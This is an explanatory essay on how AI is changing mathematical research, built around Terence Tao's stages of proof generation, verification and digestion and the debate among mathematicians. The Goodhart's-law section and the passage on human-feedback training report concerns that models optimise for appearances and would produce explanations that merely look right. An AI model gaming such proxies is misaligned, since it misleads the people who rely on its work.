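AI use can be regulated without being banned, as traffic rules regulate driving. The Erdős site has a page of advice for people who think an AI tool has solved a problem. It explains how to increase confidence in the proof before others spend time on it. Tao thought much of the advice would apply elsewhere.

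The argument for areas without AI is that people benefit from proving theorems themselves. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, notes that developing powerful theories used to go together with thinking like a mathematician and training students, but no longer does. The researcher in *Even more on AI and math* doubts that a recent proof would have been possible without years spent on related results, and wonders whether that practice would have happened if the answers had been available at the press of a button.

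Students are already asking the same question. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a student who said they had been very motivated but no longer felt like making any effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt. Another came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and asked for "some therapy". Two conversations can't show how common this is. But fewer trained mathematicians would be a loss to everybody, including people with no personal reason to prevent it.

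There is some evidence that AI need not replace practice. In February, Tao described Rado Kirov, who was formalizing the exercises in Tao's analysis textbook. After several months of working by hand, Kirov switched to Claude Code and finished three sections in a weekend, with only a few hours of active work. He had the model record the pitfalls that came up, and Tao thought such a workflow could improve people's understanding. But Kirov had already taught himself Lean, so his experience doesn't show how a beginner who started with Claude Code would fare.

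*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) asks whether "AI-vegan" papers, written without any AI, are a good use of money and effort if AI does some of the tasks better. They may well be for a doctoral thesis, because much of its purpose is to train the student. The argument is weaker for a journal article whose readers mainly want the result. Journals do not seem to be moving toward AI-vegan papers either. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus emerging that journals should primarily judge the quality of the mathematics.

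Areas of mathematics set aside as free of AI are harder to protect than pedestrian areas in a city. A city can keep cars off a street with bollards, but a forum that bans AI-written posts can't stop somebody elsewhere from solving its problems with AI. The team formalizing the sphere-packing proof had this happen when Math Inc. finished first using AI. Rules can keep AI out of a conversation, a class or an exam, and in-person exams have returned because of AI. But rules can keep it away from an open problem only if nobody outside the group knows about the problem.

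### AI planning

City planners have the legal power to refuse permission for a building or close a street, but nobody in mathematics has comparable power over an AI company. The clearest attempt at planning so far is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), which announced its formation on 21 September in a guest post on Tao's blog. It has nine members, including Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood, but not Tao. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead and invited others to join.

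The members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They say they have no power over any company's decisions. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results that its model had already produced, and they asked mathematicians for suggestions through an online form. The release followed 15 days later. Like a planner who arrives after a building is finished, the group could influence how the results were released but not whether they were produced. Even its influence over release was limited, since the physicists checking OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof kept it private despite the group's call for immediate release.

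Other proposals would change who owns the machines. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) calls for a "Mathematical Universal Machine", which would be closer to a public railway than to a private car. Mathematicians would govern it through an international organisation such as the International Mathematical Union, in partnership with an institution such as UNESCO. Independent assessors would publish its energy use and environmental impact each year. Tao's thread mentions the environmental harm done by cars, but the debate about AI proofs mostly ignores this kind of harm. The plan also calls for updating the system's knowledge of mathematics once a year, so at the 2026 pace of progress it would be far behind the private models for most of each year.

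Any new infrastructure would also need money, and existing infrastructure has been short of it. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes mathematical understanding as infrastructure that is invisible until it fails, and accuses the United States of letting it decay through budget chaos and neglect. After the government suspended federal grants to UCLA in the summer of 2025, Tao warned that the institute hosting his number theory project had emergency funds for only a few more months. The institute was still holding events in March 2026. That month, the charity Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets opened a second call for projects on AI and mathematics, with another $13 million.

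## From checking proofs to understanding them

Lean-checked problem sets and libraries of rough proofs would help mathematicians produce and verify more proofs. When Tao spoke at Stanford in May 2026, he thought the harder problem was understanding the proofs they already had.

### Three stages in May

In that talk, Tao split solving a problem into three stages. Generation means finding a complete proof, and verification means making sure it has no errors. The third stage, which he called digestion, means understanding the main ideas, connecting them with earlier work, seeing how somebody might have thought of the proof, and finding the questions it raises. Until about a year before the talk, people did most of the work at every stage, and the stages were about equally hard. Someone who spent months finding a proof usually understood it by the end, so mathematicians could reward only the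 finding and still get the understanding.

AI had since made the first two stages much faster, but digestion "has not budged". Tao called a proof that nobody understands "two-thirds of a proof", even if a computer has verified it. He said mathematics was moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and compared the change with genetics, where fast sequencing turned a shortage of data into a flood.

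This differed from his claim in March that checking ideas and evaluating them were equally scarce. By May he was saying that AI also made proofs easier to check, and formalization became far easier still over the summer. Digestion overlaps with judging whether a result matters, but people can do one without the other. An editor can reject a proof as unimportant without following it, and a student can master the proof of an unimportant result.

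"Has not budged" was an impression, and probably too strong. In the same talk, Tao said AI was useful for tasks including literature searches and condensing proofs, both of which help with digestion.

An audience member pointed out that opaque proofs are nothing new. In 1975 Endre Szemerédi proved that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. His proof was very hard to follow, and mathematicians celebrated the clearer proofs that came later, although the theorem was no longer in doubt. Tao agreed, and added that knowing a theorem is true can inspire better proofs. But he said that with "10 or 100 Szemerédi-level results" and only one Timothy Gowers, who found one of the clearer proofs, most of the results would have to wait for a clearer proof.

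### Five stages in August

Tao published a longer version on 18 August, based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asked readers to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research tasks, and to ask what they wanted from a solved problem. Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, and extends it each time he finds a way to meet the goal without helping mathematics. He ends up with five stages:

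| Stage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Generate a proof | It is wrong, like the many proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that used to arrive by email |
| Verify it | Nobody understands it |
| Explain it clearly | Nobody else uses it |
| Have mathematicians digest and accept it | It stays in its first form, in a research paper |
| Absorb it into the standard theory | – |

The term "digestion", as used in May, covered roughly the last three stages. Separating them helps because AI may affect each one differently. Explanation is the stage most open to automation, and Tao expects AI to get much better at it. But he thinks a proof can be written too smoothly. Human authors leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had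 covered in frustrated notes when he was much younger. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

Tao's experience with Bourgain's papers is a good reason for authors to mark the hard steps, but a weak reason to leave proofs rough. Tao is an exceptional reader who persisted, and his example leaves out anyone who gave up. An author who understands a proof could also mark the hard steps deliberately.

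Acceptance is slower, and Tao says authors and their tools can't secure it alone. It can also fail badly even when no AI is involved. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, recalls Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher who solved a problem of Gauss's in 1952. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, when others had proved the result and found his argument essentially valid. Heegner was an outsider, his proof drew on an older book with some imprecise statements, and its style of explicit calculation had gone out of fashion. A Lean proof would have answered the doubts about correctness, but it wouldn't have made mathematicians more interested in his work.

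Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. In it, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and teach it to students. Kepler's third law has gone through this process, so a student can now derive the inverse-square law from it in a few lines. Tao adds that AI systems succeed because they were trained on the theories this work produced.

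### Goodhart's law

Tao uses Goodhart's law to explain why these extra stages need attention now. Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, train students, sustain a community and make beautiful things. Success at one of these goals used to bring success at the others. Solving a hard problem usually produced a technique that other people took up and that eventually reached a textbook. Counting solved problems therefore gave a fair idea of progress on the other goals.

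The number of full solutions can be a very misleading measure of how much people understand. OpenAI's October release added about 234 in one day, and a day later people had apparently understood almost none of them.

Tao thinks AI makes this failure more likely, because generative models optimise for appearances and AI companies profit from achievements they can quote and benchmark. Lean may strengthen that incentive, since a company can now announce a certified solution before anyone has read it.

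In May, Tao had said that producing more proofs stops helping after a certain point. In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), his summary of a public lecture he gave at Caltech on 9 October, he blamed the current state of the subject on an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it heavily after recent events. In the future he calls Math 2.0, AI tools would help sustain the mathematical community, and mathematical understanding would help advance applications and keep them aligned with what people want.

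### The talk test

In May, Tao proposed measuring progress by whether somebody can give a talk about a proof and answer questions from the audience, rather than by counting proofs. In August he turned this into a rule of thumb for authors: a result should not be published unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified.

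The rule would exclude many AI submissions on the Erdős site, where several people have said they aren't qualified to vouch for the proofs they posted. It would allow the paper on problem 1196, because Price's co-authors could explain the argument even if he could not.

A talk is a better target than a count of proofs. An author can use an AI system to prepare for a talk, but has to learn the proof to be ready for unexpected questions. Tao wants authors to learn their proofs in this way.

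The drawback of the rule is that a result can be useful before anyone understands it. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof removed that assumption as soon as volunteers had confirmed it, and waiting years for a lecture would have needlessly delayed that benefit. The rule makes more sense for journals than for websites and Lean libraries, where people can use a certified result while acknowledging that the work is unfinished.

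### Thurston, Cohn and the declaration

Tao's talk and essay both quote William Thurston, a Fields medallist. Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota".

Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and some were advising students not to enter it because they thought he was solving everything worth solving. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and a community grew up around the work. This is one person's account of two fields, but it shows that a rapid supply of theorems can do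 the kind of harm Tao worries about even without AI.

Cohn worked for many years on the sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska solved. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he says he would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him new things to work on. He thinks a solution is valuable mainly for the insight and understanding it provides, not for the fact that it was found. But AI systems often produce what he calls "math slop", which may be correct and contain important new ideas but is awful to read. He admits that human work often goes through a similar stage, but says people try hard not to leave it there.

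The title borrows a term from programming, where technical debt is the work that a quick solution leaves for later. The metaphor fits an unexplained proof, although people who don't need the result can leave that work undone.

Cohn also argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding seldom know which question to ask. This argument is convincing for most applied work, but less so once somebody has asked the right question. Programmers can use a faster algorithm that has been proved correct in Lean, even if none of them knows why it works.

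Cohn's main example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers and their prime factors. Cohn gives Mochizuki the benefit of the doubt on correctness, but the proof has still had little of the impact that a valid proof should have, because the mathematical community can't fully understand it. Real doubts about correctness complicate the example, though a Lean proof would settle them. The Riemann proof is a clearer test of Cohn's point because its correctness is settled and hardly anyone understands it.

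Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The text, in Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It argues that:

- solutions announced in a rush leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work
- ideas from AI will not become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them
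- mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas
- other scientific and creative professions face the same problem

*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) reports that almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed the declaration within two days. That is good evidence of how mathematicians felt, but little evidence that the predicted harm will happen. The declaration makes no specific requests of AI companies. It also says that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, so it is not a call to keep AI out of mathematics.

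### Sahai and Avigad

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, disagrees that AI mostly produces slop. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he reports that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond long calculations or arguments an expert would already know.

He concludes that the world needs more mathematicians. He imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one set of AI-generated ideas, with help from AI systems. Assigning a group of five to each of the 234 full solutions from October would occupy 1,170 researchers for a year. Most of the solutions probably need less, but they came out less than six weeks after OpenAI started training the model that produced them.

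Sahai's reason for paying them is practical. Suppose an AI system designs a fusion plant that produces a terawatt of power on principles nobody had thought of. It might also prove that the plant is safe, but "a theorem can only exist within a model", and somebody has to judge how well the model fits the real plant. This answers the objection that a verified algorithm needs no explanation, at least when a mistake would be very harmful. Sahai acknowledges that AI might make that judgement, and calls this a serious position. He rejects it because people would then be making enormous decisions for reasons that no human community understands.

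Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for AI and mathematical reasoning, thinks the debate is too narrow. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he objects to the suggestion that AI will prove the theorems and leave mathematicians to look for a "meaningful residue". Mathematicians could also use neural networks to find patterns in data, for example, or search programs to find objects with a given property. He thinks companies have spent orders of magnitude more on getting LLMs to prove theorems than on such uses, so the modest record of the alternatives is a poor guide to their potential.

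He also points out that mathematicians have feared the end of their subject before. In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel complained about the abstract style of a new book on number theory and compared its author to a pig in a beautiful garden. He feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. Instead, the abstract methods became standard, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on them.

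The precedent is reassuring about unfamiliar styles of mathematics but less so about digestion, because the people who developed the abstract methods understood them and could teach them. Siegel could argue with his opponents, whereas a reader of the Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code to work from.

Avigad's optimism is conditional, because he thinks mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy if scientists and engineers stop using it to understand what they are doing and simply ask an AI system. He therefore wants mathematicians to help invent new uses of AI, and regrets that publications in computer science have counted for nothing when young mathematicians apply for jobs. Avigad and Tao agree about much of this, since both want AI to do more than add to the number of solved problems.

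### Patel's new forecast

In March, Patel asked Tao what would happen when millions of AI systems worked on science. At the time, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects them to speed up AI research so much that by 2030 AI will equal the best human experts in every field.

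"Every field" would include explaining mathematics, so if Patel is right, AI may soon digest proofs as well as Gowers could. Tao's third stage would then take as little effort as the first two.

One of Patel's reasons is AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answer. Explanation is not one of those areas, so the progress might not carry over to it directly. But Patel argues that AI will first get good at AI research and then find ways to improve everything else. Tao's doubts about rewards for exposition apply to current methods and don't rule out better ones.

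Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even on Patel's timetable, better explanations would not remove the limit on how much a person can read and learn.

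### Evidence on AI explanations

In August, Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". The grammar was close to flawless, but the emphasis was often wrong, as it had been in First Proof's June answers. It is hard to say how much this has improved, because First Proof's referees scored exposition separately in October but not in June.

People seem to understand a proof better when they ask a model about it than when they read what the model first wrote. Dana Moshkovitz got Astra to explain a construction that the AI paper on the Unique Games Conjecture had left obscure. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) finds models useful for explaining unfamiliar mathematics, though they need considerable supervision. He asks two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself.

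He warns that the models' errors are not independent. If each of three models misses a certain mistake 20% of the time, and they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, all three may miss it 20% of the time. Asking more models therefore helps less than it seems to.

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes mathematics videos, wants academic credit for the "motivated explanation", which introduces a new idea only after showing the reader why anyone would want it, whereas a proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere.

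An Olympiad problem that Venkatesh discusses shows the difference. It asks for which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stays the same for all large *n*. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, it does not:

- *n* = 5 gives 35 and 245, with greatest common divisor 35
- *n* = 6 gives 67 and 731, with greatest common divisor 1

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system worked directly with remainders on division by *ab* + 1, which is 7 in this example. For any *a* and *b*, *ab* + 1 divides both expressions for infinitely many *n*. If the greatest common divisor eventually stopped changing, *ab* + 1 would have to divide both for every large enough *n*, which is possible only when *a* = *b* = 1.

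The proof is short, but it doesn't show why anyone would think of *ab* + 1. Venkatesh reached the same number by looking at remainders on division by one prime at a time, as number theorists routinely do. He found that the primes that cause trouble are those that divide *ab* + 1, which gives a reason to consider that number.

Sanderson says "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". But he thinks whether it is clear where each new idea came from is close to a yes-or-no question. Developers might be able to train models on the answers. When somebody at Stanford asked about using human feedback to train AI to digest proofs, Tao answered, "My short answer is no." He expected models to learn to write papers that look like explanations but emphasise the wrong things.

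His objection is strongest against scores based on the text alone. Researchers could instead give two groups of students different explanations of a theorem, then give both groups a new problem that requires the theorem's main idea. This test would be slow and expensive, but a misleading explanation would be unlikely to pass it. The test would still miss what Tao says takes years to appear, such as an unexpected connection with another field.

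### Good ideas and candidate ideas

The strongest criticism of the March claim is that AI made candidate ideas easy to produce, but science never lacked them. Goedecke illustrates this with an invented "Goedecke set", which contains all natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. It includes 23, because 2 + 3 = 5, but not 22. Anyone can invent definitions like this, but finding out which ones matter can take years or decades.

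Bessis illustrates the difference with one of his own papers. Proving the main theorem was straightforward, and so was stating it exactly. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Someone who counted only theorems and proofs would miss nearly all of the work.

The criticism was right in March, when Tao found most of AI's suggestions for hard steps unhelpful. It is harder to defend after October, because Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative" and Sahai speaks of beautiful ideas. AI can now produce at least some good ideas for solving problems that people have already posed. No one has yet shown that it can produce definitions or theories that mathematicians adopt, but a few months is too short to tell, as it was for Copernicus's theory.

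### Who needs the digestion

Understanding limits how fast human mathematicians can work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. A 50% gain means the same work takes two thirds of the time, so if the automated parts now take no time at all, they were only a third of the job. dynomight considers removing the human brain from the process altogether, but thinks mathematics could go a lot faster with people still in it.

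The need for people to digest proofs may not limit mathematics done by machines. AI systems can already build on proofs that no person has digested. Some of OpenAI's October papers rely on others from the same release, and the agents in Anthropic's second run at Fermat's Last Theorem started from lemmas that earlier agents had proved. That run also produced a much shorter proof, which is a small step towards machines digesting their own work. Tao points out that AI learned from well-organised human theories, so it depended on human digestion in the past, but this doesn't show that people must keep doing it.

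Machines may also need different concepts from ours. Venkatesh argues that number theorists like to work with primes because arithmetic with remainders then follows much the same rules as school arithmetic, which saves memory and effort. AlphaProof lacks that school background and has different memory limits. If machines don't need the shortcuts that suit human minds, their mathematics could become so different from ours that today's mathematicians would struggle to read it.

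Mathematical progress could also stall even if AI becomes superhuman at mathematics. Litt told a story about such a future at an OpenAI summit in August (*The End of Mathematics*, 2026), presenting it as something to avoid rather than a prediction. If it came true, digestion would be a bottleneck for mathematics itself.

Part of the disagreement is about what mathematics is. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that AI does not threaten mathematics, because "mathematical truth simply exists", but does threaten the human infrastructure for understanding it. On this view, a proof adds to mathematical knowledge once it is correct, and understanding it is a separate problem for people. Venkatesh prefers Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of "mental objects with reproducible properties". If this means that one person must be able to reproduce an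 idea in another's mind, a proof that nobody can communicate is not yet fully part of mathematics.

Under the second definition, Tao's claim that digestion is the bottleneck is almost a tautology. Machine progress could not refute it, because progress that people don't understand would not count. The claim is more informative if it is about consequences, such as whether engineers can use a result safely or whether students still enter the subject, because evidence could then prove it wrong.

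People can value understanding mathematics without wanting to slow AI down. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or machines make the discoveries. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (2026), Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue think it is a mistake to look for abilities that machines lack, because the value of understanding a proof never depended on being better at it than someone else. Their argument may be less reassuring to students who need jobs than to tenured professors.

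In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggests that mathematicians spend less time asking what will happen to mathematics and more time asking what they want to happen. AI systems might learn to explain every proof they write, but people would still have to choose which explanations were worth a year of their time.
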